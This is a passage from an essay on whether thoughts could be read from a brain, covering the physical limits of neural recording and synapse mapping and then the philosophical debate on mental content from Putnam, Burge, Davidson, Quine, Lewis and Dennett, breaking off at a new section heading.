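In 2013 electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once, and a light microscope could record about 100,000 in a young zebrafish, whose brain is transparent, at less than one image a second. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest electrode probes recorded several thousand neurons, and two-photon microscopes had recorded about a million in the cortex of a mouse, twice a second. These microscopes detect calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires and lingers there, so they miss many individual spikes. Newer proteins respond directly to voltage, and experimenters have used them to follow more than 300 neurons in mouse cortex at 400 images a second for over 20 minutes, and between 25,000 and 33,000 in a zebrafish at about 200 a second. But the proteins are dim, and the strong light they require damages cells.

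Sampling a million neurons twice a second produces two million samples a second, about 1/37,500 of the rate needed for the mouse. No one has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 neurons.

*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of neurons electrodes can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years, and that optical methods have improved faster. Extrapolating from these trends, the paper estimates that researchers might record every neuron in a mouse brain between two decades and a century later. This range is so wide that the trends give only a rough idea of when it could happen. The trends also track how many neurons are recorded but not how fast, so a method could reach all 75 million neurons and still miss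 most of their spikes.

These experiments also fall short of Dyson's standard of harmlessness. In most of the largest experiments, the animal has a glass window in its skull, altered genes, and its head clamped under a microscope. A mouse can walk about carrying a two-photon microscope that weighs under three grams, but then the number of neurons recorded drops to about a thousand. The record figures therefore overstate how much data is currently available to an observer who wants to know what an undisturbed mouse thinks.

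### Why maps of synapses come from dead tissue

Recording activity and mapping structure require different instruments. An instrument that records spikes has to be fast, but it only needs to distinguish neurons 20 micrometres apart. A map of synapses must show details a thousand times smaller, though it can take months to make. To make one, a laboratory fixes and slices a brain, as Bae and colleagues did, and stains it with heavy metals to make the details visible under an electron microscope. Software then traces every fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

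The tissue must be sliced because electrons do not travel far through it. Even if they did, the radiation would kill the person being scanned. At a typical energy of 100,000 electronvolts, a beam that sends one electron through each square nanometre deposits about 66,000 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation). A whole-body dose of 4 or 5 gray kills about half of the people who receive it without treatment.

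One electron per square nanometre is also too few for a clear picture. Electrons arrive at random, so a small feature shows up only if enough of them pass through it. If the feature differs in brightness from its surroundings by a fraction C, a common rule of thumb asks for (5/C)² electrons. For a feature d nanometres wide, the dose is then roughly

66,000 × (5/C)² / d² gray

With a contrast of 10%, which is generous for tissue without a metal stain, this gives the following doses:

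| Smallest visible detail | Approximate dose |
|---|---|
| 4 nanometres | 10 million gray |
| 10 nanometres | 1.6 million gray |
| 100 nanometres | 16,000 gray |
| 1 micrometre | 160 gray |

The dose falls to the lethal level of 4 or 5 gray only when the detail is about six micrometres wide, which is far too coarse to show a synapse. Doctors give small parts of the brain up to about 60 gray over several weeks to treat a tumour, but an image at 100 nanometres would need hundreds of times more. The estimate is crude, and a better detector or better use of prior knowledge might reduce the dose by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but imaging at the scale of a synapse would require reducing it by a factor of several hundred thousand.

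X-rays can pass through a whole head, but the same conflict arises because a sharper image requires more of them and each one absorbed does damage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Bosch and colleagues used X-rays to distinguish individual synapses, at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres. The tissue was dead, and the team still had to freeze it and embed it in a radiation-resistant resin. Marblestone and colleagues expected tissue damage to limit X-ray recordings of brain activity to a few minutes at most.

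Light is much gentler, but an ordinary light microscope cannot resolve a synapse. Expansion microscopy gets round this by infusing the tissue with a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly, until light can separate details that were too close together. Swelling a piece of mouse cortex to about sixteen times its width gave an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and the microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. The process also preserves labels that identify particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show. However, a living brain could not be swollen this way.

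For synapses, Bohr's suspicion is close to right, though not for the reason he gave. Measuring them with electrons or X-rays would kill the animal because of the energy deposited, not because of complementarity or the need to follow single atoms. A defender of the engineering view can reply that these are only the current methods, and that a probe already inside the brain might inspect a synapse from close by without radiation. No known law forbids that, but nobody has worked out a budget for such a probe as Marblestone and colleagues did for spikes, so there is much less reason to think it would work.

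### The maps so far and what they cost

The engineering view has a much better record with dead brains. A laboratory can preserve a dead brain and take years to image it, with no limit on heat or displaced volume. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that mapping a mammal's brain in this way is difficult but does not face the fundamental limits that recording its activity seems to face.

Researchers have complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. A map published in 2025 covers both the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which contain about 166,000 neurons in total. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a young zebrafish at the scale of synapses and are still correcting the traced fibres.

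Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that Bae and colleagues mapped, after recording its activity, is about 0.2% of the brain. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of its axons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it. The first release included 104 neurons that reviewers had finished correcting, each of which took more than three and a half hours.

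Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion. The same group expects a comprehensive mouse programme, which would include more than the map, to need between $100 million and about $1 billion. Even if all of that went to the map, the cost per neuron would have to fall to between $1.40 and $14. Most of the saving would have to come from making error correction cheaper, since one 2023 estimate put correction at over 95% of the cost of a mouse map. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues think correction now costs about as much as taking the images.

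Photographing a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. At a resolution of ten nanometres in every direction, the pictures would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) before compression. This would cost as much as a big scientific facility, and several countries have paid more for a telescope or a particle accelerator. But a human brain would occupy some 30,000 electron microscopes for ten years at current speeds, and at $100 per neuron the bill would be $8.6 trillion.

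Funding would let researchers map one brain at one moment, but that map might not be enough to predict the brain's activity. The table compares the main methods as of 2025 and includes molecular recorders, which were still a proposal.

| Method | Finest detail | Speed | Coverage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Single neurons within about 0.1 mm | Under a millisecond | Up to a few thousand neurons | Surgery, displaced tissue, scarring |
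| Calcium imaging | Single neurons | About 2 to 30 images a second | Up to a million neurons in mouse cortex | Window in skull, altered genes, some light damage |
| Voltage imaging | Single neurons | 200 to 400 images a second | Over 300 neurons in a mouse, about 30,000 in a zebrafish | As for calcium imaging, with stronger light |
| Functional MRI | About 1 mm | Seconds | Whole human brain | No surgery, but the person must lie still |
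| Functional ultrasound | About 0.1 mm | About 0.4 seconds | Over 30% of a human brain | Usually an opening or window in the skull |
| Molecular recorders (proposed) | Single neurons | Seconds, or milliseconds with a timing signal | Every engineered cell | Altered genes, and tissue destroyed to read the record |
| Electron microscopy | About 4 nm | None (static) | Whole fly brain, 1 mm³ of mouse or human | Brain or sample destroyed |
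| Expansion microscopy | About 20 nm | None (static) | About 0.001 mm³ at this detail | Brain or sample destroyed |
| X-ray microscopy | Under 40 nm | None (static) | Small samples at this detail | Brain or sample destroyed |

Every method that shows synapses kills the tissue, and the methods that are safe for a healthy person cannot show single neurons. If Ruth's belief about the bank depends on the strengths of particular synapses, imaging those synapses in detail would currently require destroying her brain.

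### Whether a human brain is out of reach for good

Zanichelli and colleagues reject the engineering view for humans. They write that recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron is "permanently out of reach", and that the conflict between detail and coverage looks fundamental rather than technological. Elsewhere in the same survey they claim only that the barriers are insurmountable with current or near-future technology. Their evidence supports this weaker claim much better. They point out that electrodes record only the tissue immediately around them, that covering the brain would take an infeasible number of implants, and that the tissue would react badly to so many. These are serious objections to electrodes, but showing that such a recording is permanently impossible would also require ruling out methods that nobody has invented.

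The mouse heat limit can be extended to humans. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that blood cools a mouse's brain about as well as a human one, so roughly the same 80 milliwatts per gram should apply to both. A human brain of 1,300 grams could then absorb about 100 watts. Its 86 billion neurons would produce 8.6 × 10¹³ bits a second, which allows about 1.2 picojoules per bit. This is more than the limit for the mouse, because human neurons are less densely packed. However, 100 watts is about as much as a resting adult's whole body gives off, and the body would have to get rid of this additional heat.

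Wiring becomes a serious problem at the scale of a human brain. With ten neurons to an electrode, the brain would need 8.6 billion electrodes. If each wire ran five centimetres on average and the whole set displaced 1% of the brain, no wire could be thicker than about 0.2 micrometres, a fifth of the thickness of a bacterium. A surgeon would have to place billions of these wires without cutting the blood supply. It is hard to imagine anyone doing this, but it is also hard to find a law of nature that makes it impossible, so a task can count as "only engineering" even if no one will ever carry it out.

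### What would vindicate the view

The engineering view is difficult to refute, because its defenders can respond to any method's failure by pointing to another that nobody has tried. But they can say what would count as success. For activity, it would mean recording at least 90% of the neurons in a mouse, at a thousand samples a second, for several hours while the animal moved freely. The mouse should learn, sleep and behave like its unrecorded littermates, and its brain should show no unusual damage afterwards. A zebrafish or a fly would be a sensible place to start, since several of the methods already cover most of a zebrafish's brain at lower speeds. Success in a mouse would show that Dyson was right about mammals, and would leave size as the main difference between a mouse and a person.

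To show that synapses can be read harmlessly, an experimenter would have to map them in a piece of living brain, let the animal live for a while, then fix and slice the same piece, map it again with an electron microscope, and compare the two maps. Synapses change, so the maps would not match exactly, but comparing electron-microscope maps of two different animals would show how much agreement to expect by chance. The animal should also still remember what it had learned before the first map. Without such a demonstration, the main reason to think synapses can be read harmlessly is that nothing is known to prohibit it, whereas harmless recording of spikes at least has a budget that physics allows.

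## The view that thoughts are not fixed by what is inside the head

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that even God could not have found out "whom we were speaking of" by looking into the minds of two people in conversation. The remark follows an example in which two people hear a word and both think of a certain man. Wittgenstein supposes that each of them silently says the same words, which he calls "only a germ". They express a thought about that man only because they belong to a language and have a context.

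Another of Wittgenstein's examples involves a bank. Suppose Ruth tells a friend, "Wait for me by the bank," in a town with two banks. Wittgenstein denies that meaning one bank rather than the other is an experience she has while she speaks. She may picture a building, but the picture might fit both. He accepts that something connects a speaker's words with the right thing, but he looks for it in wider facts, such as what Ruth was planning and what she would have answered if her friend had asked which bank she meant.

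Some of these facts may lie inside Ruth. What she would have answered presumably depends on her brain, and an observer who understood its wiring could perhaps work it out. But the meaning of her answer would also depend on her surroundings. If she said "the one on Mill Street", she would mean a particular bank only because she lives in a town with a particular Mill Street. Wittgenstein only remarked on the matter, but three later philosophers argued explicitly for a similar conclusion by imagining cases in which everything inside the head stays the same and the surroundings or the past are different.

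### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth except that a different compound takes the place of H₂O in its rivers, rain and seas. He shortens the compound's long formula to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids. An Earthman of that time, Oscar, had a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, experiences and inner monologue. Yet Putnam holds that "water" applied only to H₂O when Oscar used it and only to XYZ when his twin did, just as it did on each planet two centuries later.

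Putnam's target was a theory of language. Philosophers had assumed that knowing what a word means is a matter of one's inner psychological state, and also that the meaning of a word determines which things it applies to. The two Oscars share an inner state but their words apply to different liquids, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He still described the two men as having the same thoughts. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, took the further step from words to thoughts, which gives this argument:

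1. Oscar and his twin could be alike in everything inside them that matters to thinking.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies only to H₂O, and his twin's only to XYZ.
3. Each man uses the word to express his beliefs, so Oscar's beliefs are about water and his twin's are about XYZ.
4. Beliefs that differ in this way differ in content.
5. So what is inside a person's head does not fix the content of all their beliefs.

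The two men could not be exact physical duplicates, since a human body is mostly water. Burge concedes this and suggests using aluminium as the example instead, since Oscar may never have swallowed any. Putnam had already imagined a Twin Earth where pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum".

It is less obvious that "water" excluded XYZ before anyone could tell the difference. Putnam argues that it did, because people who teach the word by pointing at a glass intend it to cover whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, and only investigation can show what is the same liquid. But one could also insist that the word covers anything similar enough to drink and swim in, and usage in 1750 may not have settled which reading is right.

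Putnam's example of trees avoids that doubt. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each was exactly the same. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because he relied on other people who could distinguish them. He called this reliance the division of linguistic labour. Someone who examined his brain would have found two words with the same information attached, and would have had to consult his community to learn which trees each word referred to.

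According to another objection, the two Oscars' beliefs concern different liquids but have the same content. Two people in different cities who both think "it is raining here" are arguably thinking the same thing about different places. Perhaps "water" works like "here" and means the watery stuff in one's own surroundings. Burge replies that "here" refers to a new place whenever the speaker moves, but "water" does not change in this way. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid in a glass "water", he would be mistaken. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, argues that Burge's version of the argument fails but that a convincing one can be built on Putnam's story.

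The Twin Earth argument applies most clearly to thoughts about natural kinds, such as water, aluminium and elms, and about anything else for which people depend on experts. It does not affect the attitude a person takes. In Burge's version, an Earthman hopes there is water within twenty miles and his counterpart hopes there is XYZ, so an observer of either brain might still discover that its owner was hoping rather than fearing.

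Burge is more cautious about thoughts that concern particular objects. In his example, a man called Alfred believes that an apple in front of him is wholesome. If the apple had been a different one that looked identical but was rotten inside, Alfred's belief would have been false, but Burge sees no need to say that its content would have been different. Alfred would have applied the same content to another apple. Ruth and the duplicate who uses a different bank are in a similar position. An observer would need to know their surroundings to tell which bank each has in mind, but perhaps not to tell what each thinks about it.

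### Narrow content

If the two Oscars both reach for a glass because they are thirsty, their minds seem to have something in common. Philosophers call this narrow content, meaning content that does not depend on a person's surroundings, as opposed to broad content, which does. Whether narrow content exists is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002).

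One way to make the idea precise is to treat narrow content as a rule that takes a setting and gives a broad content. If n is the rule that the two Oscars share, then

n(Earth) = water, and n(Twin Earth) = XYZ

On this proposal, a perfect observer of Oscar's brain could in principle discover n, and would need to know which planet he lived on only to work out from n that he was thinking about water. Inner structure would therefore fix a large part of what Oscar thinks.

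The shared content is hard to specify. Describing it as "the clear liquid that falls as rain" may not help, because the meaning of "liquid" may depend on surroundings as much as the meaning of "water" does. Philosophers also disagree about how much of the mind is narrow. The American philosopher John Searle holds that ordinary beliefs and desires are in the head, while Burge denies that any interesting beliefs or desires are narrow. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, proposed that scientific psychology should study only inner states. It is hard to deny that the two Oscars share something that explains why they behave alike. Whether this is a content, or only a mechanism that has different contents in different places, depends on one's theory of content.

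### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, had already described a case in which only the community changes. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it is better to have than liver cancer. He then comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

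Burge next imagines the same man living the same life in a community where doctors and dictionaries use the word "arthritis" more broadly, for ailments outside the joints as well. The man has the same diseases, makes the same movements, hears the same words and feels the same pains, up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor. The argument runs as follows:

1. The actual patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, although he misunderstands what arthritis is.
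2. He could have had the same physical history and the same experiences in a community that used the word more broadly.
3. In that community his word would not have meant arthritis, and he would have had no other word for it, so he would not have had beliefs about arthritis.
4. So the content of his beliefs depends on his community as well as on what is inside him.

This argument covers far more thoughts than Twin Earth does, because it applies to any concept a person can use without fully understanding it. Ruth may think that every business that cashes cheques is a bank. If she had grown up among people who used the word "bank" that way, her brain could have been the same, but on Burge's account she would not have believed that the bank closes at five. Her belief would have involved the concept of a broader class of business.

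Not everyone accepts that the patient's belief is about arthritis in the ordinary sense. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson recalls making a similar mistake when he thought that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. He asks what a third person should report if he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both said that Carl had arthritis. Burge would say that they expressed the same belief. Davidson replies that a careful reporter, speaking by telephone to a doctor trying to diagnose Carl, would add that Davidson thought arthritis must come from calcium. He concludes that the report is not quite right without this addition. Burge can answer that the shorter report is true but misleading. Michael McKinsey also denies that the patient's case poses a serious problem for those who hold that thoughts depend only on the individual.

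Davidson's objection has some force. Burge's argument relies heavily on everyday reports of belief, but people often word these reports in whatever way is convenient, so they are only a loose guide to what somebody believes. An observer would understand the patient better by learning that he thinks arthritis can spread to the thigh than by looking up "arthritis" in a dictionary the patient has never read.

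### Swampman

Davidson, who agrees with Putnam and Burge that surroundings matter, told a story of his own in the same paper (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, and appears to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson holds that Swampman does not recognise the friends, remember the house or mean anything by the sounds he makes. The argument is:

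1. Thoughts and words are about things in the world only if they rest on a history of causal contact with the world.
2. Swampman is physically just like Davidson but has no such history.
3. So Swampman has no thoughts, and a brain's present physical state does not guarantee that its owner is thinking anything.

If this argument works, it applies to every thought about the world, including the thought's attitude. Davidson adds that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history, so this is not an argument against artificial minds.

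The conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts depends mainly on the requirement of a history. Davidson defends this requirement by considering how anyone learns what other people mean. If only sightings of the moon cause a person to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". But Swampman is already disposed to say "there's the moon" when he sees it, and it is not clear why an interpreter should have to wait until he has done so. Many philosophers reject the conclusion outright. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which defends a theory that bases content on evolution and learning, reports an informal survey in which the writer's colleagues gave this case as their main reason for not adopting such theories.

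Davidson compares beliefs to sunburn. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. Another person's skin could be in exactly the same condition for a different reason. Davidson grants that a scientist who knew every physical science but could examine only the skin, and not its history, could not tell that it was sunburnt. In the same way, he argues, a belief can be a state of the brain even though people identify it partly by its causes outside the brain. Putnam's slogan is therefore misleading, because thoughts may be in the head although nobody could identify them by looking only there.

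Oscar can know what he believes about water without knowing its chemistry. When he says what he believes, he uses the word "water" again, and the same surroundings give that word its meaning, so his answer is right. An outside observer of his brain would have to investigate his planet before they could tell what he believes.

### Rival translations

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a different difficulty in 1960. He imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past, one of them says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the word might refer to either of those instead. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate "the same as", and a rival could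 translate that phrase as "part of the same animal as". Quine argued that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, in any circumstances, and still give incompatible translations.

He later gave a more general method for producing rival interpretations. Pair every physical object x with the region of space and time that it fills, g(x). Reinterpret each name so that it refers to the region instead of the object, and reinterpret each predicate F as F*, which is true of a region exactly when F is true of the object that fills it. Then for any object a,

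F*(g(a)) is true if and only if F(a) is true

Ruth's sentence "The bank is shut" is now about a region that a shut bank fills. It is true in the same circumstances as before, and so is every other sentence built from these names and predicates. The truth of whole sentences therefore does not determine what their parts refer to.

Scientists often face rival theories that fit the evidence, and they do not conclude that there is no truth to discover. One could object that the same should hold for translation. Quine answered that translation is different because even all the physical facts, including those about the speakers' nerves, would leave more than one translation manual acceptable, and he saw no further fact that could make one of them correct.

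Quine's argument is independent of externalism. Putnam thinks there is a fact about what Oscar's word applies to, and that it depends partly on Oscar's surroundings. Quine's linguist can already see the surroundings, including the rabbit, and still has to choose between translations. More context would solve Putnam's problem but might not solve Quine's. Someone could also hold that all content is in the head and still accept that several interpretations of what is in the head are equally good.

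Whether the choice between interpretations is really open depends on what may count for or against them. If only speakers' patterns of assent count, rival interpretations are hard to exclude. If causes inside the brain count too, evidence that the speakers' visual systems follow whole animals as units would be a reason to prefer "rabbit" to "rabbit part". David Lewis, who asked how to work out a person's beliefs from all the physical facts about them, hoped that enough such constraints would leave no serious rivals. But an interpretation that replaces objects with the regions they fill is harder to exclude, because anything that responds to a bank also responds to something in the region the bank fills.

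### Externalism and brain-reading technology

Externalism has also entered the debate about brain-recording technology. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data, and campaigners elsewhere have called for "neurorights" against machines that read minds. In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (*Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, 2025), Rainey asks whether the brain is a sufficient basis for identifying mental content, and answers no, or at most a qualified no. He aims to raise enough doubt that people should stop describing these machines as mind readers, but does not try to prove externalism.

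Rainey draws on Putnam and Burge, and on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's proposal that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it as others rely on their brains. Rainey also draws on the enactivist view that perceiving is a skill, which involves the body and the environment as well as the brain. The last two ideas place some of the vehicles of thought outside the head, whereas Putnam's argument concerns what determines content. If Ruth kept the bank's hours in a notebook, a brain scan might miss them, but an observer could read the notebook.

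Rainey proposes the term "mental state prediction" instead, because decoders rely on correlations between brain activity and known experiences. He made a similar case earlier, in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* (Rainey, 2024), about a decoder that turns brain scans into sentences. He thinks the main danger is that institutions will trust such predictions over what people say about themselves and reduce people to streams of data. He recommends controls on brain data and concludes that new neurorights do not appear necessary, because the technology does not strictly infringe mental privacy in any new way.

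The warning about trusting predictions too much is sound whether or not externalism is true. The conclusion about privacy does not follow from externalism, as the example of a private letter shows. Putnam's argument was originally about words, and the ink in a letter does not fix what the letter is about, just as Oscar's brain does not fix what he is thinking about. Yet anyone who knows the language and the people involved can read the letter, and opening it violates the writer's privacy. Rainey replies that the words are at least on the page, while it is unclear whether mental content is in the brain. But the words on the page are a vehicle for content, and experiments would have to establish whether brains contain vehicles that an observer can identify.

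Besides brain data, the experimenters whom Rainey criticises know which language their volunteers speak, which planet they live on and usually what they have just seen or heard. The thought experiments depend on withholding such information. An investigator with a perfect but unlabelled map of Ruth's brain could not tell whether she had grown up with water or XYZ, or which of two identical towns contained her bank. An investigator who also had her address and history could answer both questions from those alone. Externalism therefore counts against inferring content from inner structure alone, but not by itself against inferring it from structure and context together. The investigator would still have to discover from the map that Ruth has a belief about closing times at all, and externalism does not show that this is impossible.

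## The view that a thought is read when it is reliably predicted

An investigator who had a map of Ruth's brain, her address and her whole history would still need rules for inferring from these facts that she believes the bank closes at five. Lewis (1974) proposed some in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl: his every movement, the mass and charge of every particle in him, the light, sound and chemicals he absorbs, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about Karl's mind and must work out from these facts what Karl believes and wants, and what his sentences mean.

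Lewis was asking how physical facts determine mental ones, not proposing a method that anyone could carry out in practice. He assumed that two Karls alike in all these physical respects could not differ in their beliefs. Putnam's argument is compatible with this assumption, because the physical facts include Karl's past and the substances he has absorbed. Oscar drank H₂O and his twin drank XYZ, so the interpreter could tell them apart. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had still put the problem too individualistically, in a way that would be right only if Karl were a unique being.

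### Six constraints on an interpretation

Lewis held that a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy six principles, at least approximately:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants roughly what the interpreter would have believed and wanted after a life like his, including any mistakes that his evidence would have encouraged.
- **Rationalisation:** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
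- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to try to speak the truth and expect it of each other. If a word in their language means that a lion is present, he avoids shouting it when there is no lion, and expects a lion when he hears it.
- **Generativity:** A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- **Manifestation:** Unless Karl has a reason to lie or keep a secret, the sentences he is disposed to utter express things he believes.
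- **The triangle:** Karl's beliefs and desires come out the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in their own.

These principles are common sense, as Lewis intended. He thought they implicitly define belief and desire, so that anyone who replaced them with specialist scientific findings would no longer be talking about belief and desire. Rationality is therefore part of what it takes to have beliefs. On this account, if a neuroscientist found states in Karl's brain that matched banks and closing times but gave him no reason for anything he did or would do, those states would not be his beliefs.

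Lewis states the rationalisation principle in terms of decision theory. Of all the things Karl could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Suppose paying in a cheque today is worth v to Ruth, and leaving work at half past four costs her c. She is sure that the bank closes at either five or six, and she gives five a probability of p. If she leaves at half past four, she gets v − c. If she leaves at a quarter past five, which costs her nothing, she can pay in the cheque only if the bank closes at six, so her expected utility is (1 − p)v. Leaving early is the better choice when

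v − c > (1 − p)v, which means p > c/v

If the cheque is worth ten times the trouble of leaving early, Ruth should leave at half past four even if she thinks there is only a 15% chance that the bank closes at five. Many combinations of beliefs and desires would explain her leaving. The interpreter can narrow them down by asking what she would do if leaving early were more trouble. The interpreter can also use the principle of charity. If she read a notice on the bank's door last week that said it closed at five, and nothing has given her reason to doubt it, she probably believes it.

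The interpreter knows the state of every neuron but makes little direct use of this knowledge. In the procedure that Lewis prefers, the interpreter uses the physical facts to learn how Karl behaves and what evidence he has had. The interpreter works out his beliefs and desires from these, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then works out what his words mean. Karl's neurons matter because they help to determine what he would do in situations that never arise. No principle requires the interpreter to find a separate state in his brain for each belief.

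Lewis accepted that some questions about Karl may have no single answer. Quine's examples convinced him that the meanings of whole sentences do not determine the meanings of their parts. Someone with confused desires, such as a compulsive thief, may also fit several interpretations equally badly. But Lewis denied that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

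### Whether the brain stores sentences

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett makes prediction more central. In his introduction to *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981), he asks what two people have in common when they both believe that snow is white. His answer is that someone can "predictively" attribute the belief to each of them. They need not share a physical state, or even a state of some program that both their brains run. He thinks this answer becomes informative, though it sounds circular, once there is a systematic way of making such attributions. Likewise, two machines built from different materials can count as being in the same computational state because the same abstract description predicts what both will do.

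An alternative view is that beliefs are sentences in the brain's own code, which scientists might learn to read. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, examines this idea through the case of Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Love may have blinded Sam to their faults, or he may know they are bad and want to help his son. He would never admit to the second, and everything he does fits both explanations. Most people feel he must really believe one thing or the other. If so, a neuroscientist might match Sam's brain states with the beliefs he openly holds, learn the code from them, and use it to check whether he secretly thinks the paintings are bad.

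According to Dennett, such a code would need a grammar and a finite vocabulary, so that someone who had learned it could read new sentences. Different sentences would have to differ physically in ways an instrument could detect. Their contents would have to fit Sam's life and mostly agree with one another. Sam's brain would also need a mechanism that read the sentences and used them to control what he did.

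Requiring a code to have a reader rules out some accurate codes. Dennett cites a report that nerve signals in a locust carry exact information about the position of its wings, although the insect apparently does not use it. When experimenters replaced these signals with random ones, the locust flew just as well. A scientist could learn the position of the wings by recording the signals, but this would not show that the locust was keeping track of its wings.

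Dennett also asks whether a surgeon who could read the code could write in it. Suppose the surgeon writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. A friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom might be baffled and take it back, or he might insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Neither response would show that he believed he had a brother. In a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett adds that Tom might invent a name, a job and a family for the brother, in which case the surgeon would have put in something that produced many beliefs.

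The example is good evidence that nobody can hold such a belief in isolation. It is weaker evidence about how beliefs are stored, because the original essay acknowledges that a brain could store the whole group of beliefs as sentences.

Dennett has a better argument about storage. People believe that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not green, and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. They have endlessly many such beliefs, too many for a brain to store a sentence for each. A brain might store a core of perhaps a hundred thousand facts, a figure Dennett takes from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and deduce the rest as needed. But the mechanism that made the deductions would need information about which facts were relevant and what followed from them. If it stored this information as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to consult those, and so on without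 end. The brain must therefore hold at least some information in another form. Ruth might still store the bank's hours as a sentence, and Dennett allows that facts people pick up in words are the most likely to be stored that way.

Even then, finding the sentence would not show that the person believed it. Dennett remembers a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", and would repeat it if someone offered him money for the answer, but he does not count it among his beliefs. Similarly, an official who found the words of a loyalty oath in someone's brain would not learn from them whether that person was loyal.

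### Reading judgments instead of beliefs

Dennett finds a sentence code more plausible for judgments, the thoughts that occur to people at particular moments, than for beliefs. Ruth has countless beliefs, but on his account she makes one judgment at a time, in definite words. A mechanism with a grammar could represent any of infinitely many judgments without storing them all. If the brain works this way, a scientist might be able to read the thought "the bank closes at five" as Ruth looks at the clock.

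Reading Sam's judgments might still not reveal his beliefs. Dennett imagines that Sam's dying thought is that he fathered a great artist. Sam could think this sincerely and still be deceiving himself, so a scientist who read the thought would not know which account of him was right.

The brain may also use a code that no outsider could learn from examples. Dennett describes a row of nine light bulbs, which can form 2⁹ = 512 on-off patterns. If each pattern stands for a number in binary notation, an observer who learns the system can read patterns they have never seen. If someone assigns the numbers at random, the row carries just as much information, but an observer who knows 500 of the patterns cannot match the other twelve to their numbers. Scientists who found such a code in a brain would have to work out the meaning of each state separately, from its role in the person's behaviour. Dennett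 holds that if two interpretations predicted the same behaviour, the content would be indeterminate. In that case, Sam might not definitely believe either thing about the paintings.

This conclusion depends on whether we count only what Sam does or also what he would do. The two accounts agree about everything he actually does, but they probably disagree about what he would do in some situations that never arise. Suppose someone offered him a secret bet on whether critics would admire the paintings in fifty years. If love had blinded him, he would bet that they would, and if he was only being loyal, he would bet against it. A neuroscientist who understood his brain well enough might predict his choice without offering the bet, even if his brain contained no sentences. Brain data could therefore settle cases that a biography leaves open. Dennett's conclusion is much more convincing when two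 accounts agree about every possible test, but it is not clear that these two do.

### Telling faces from houses

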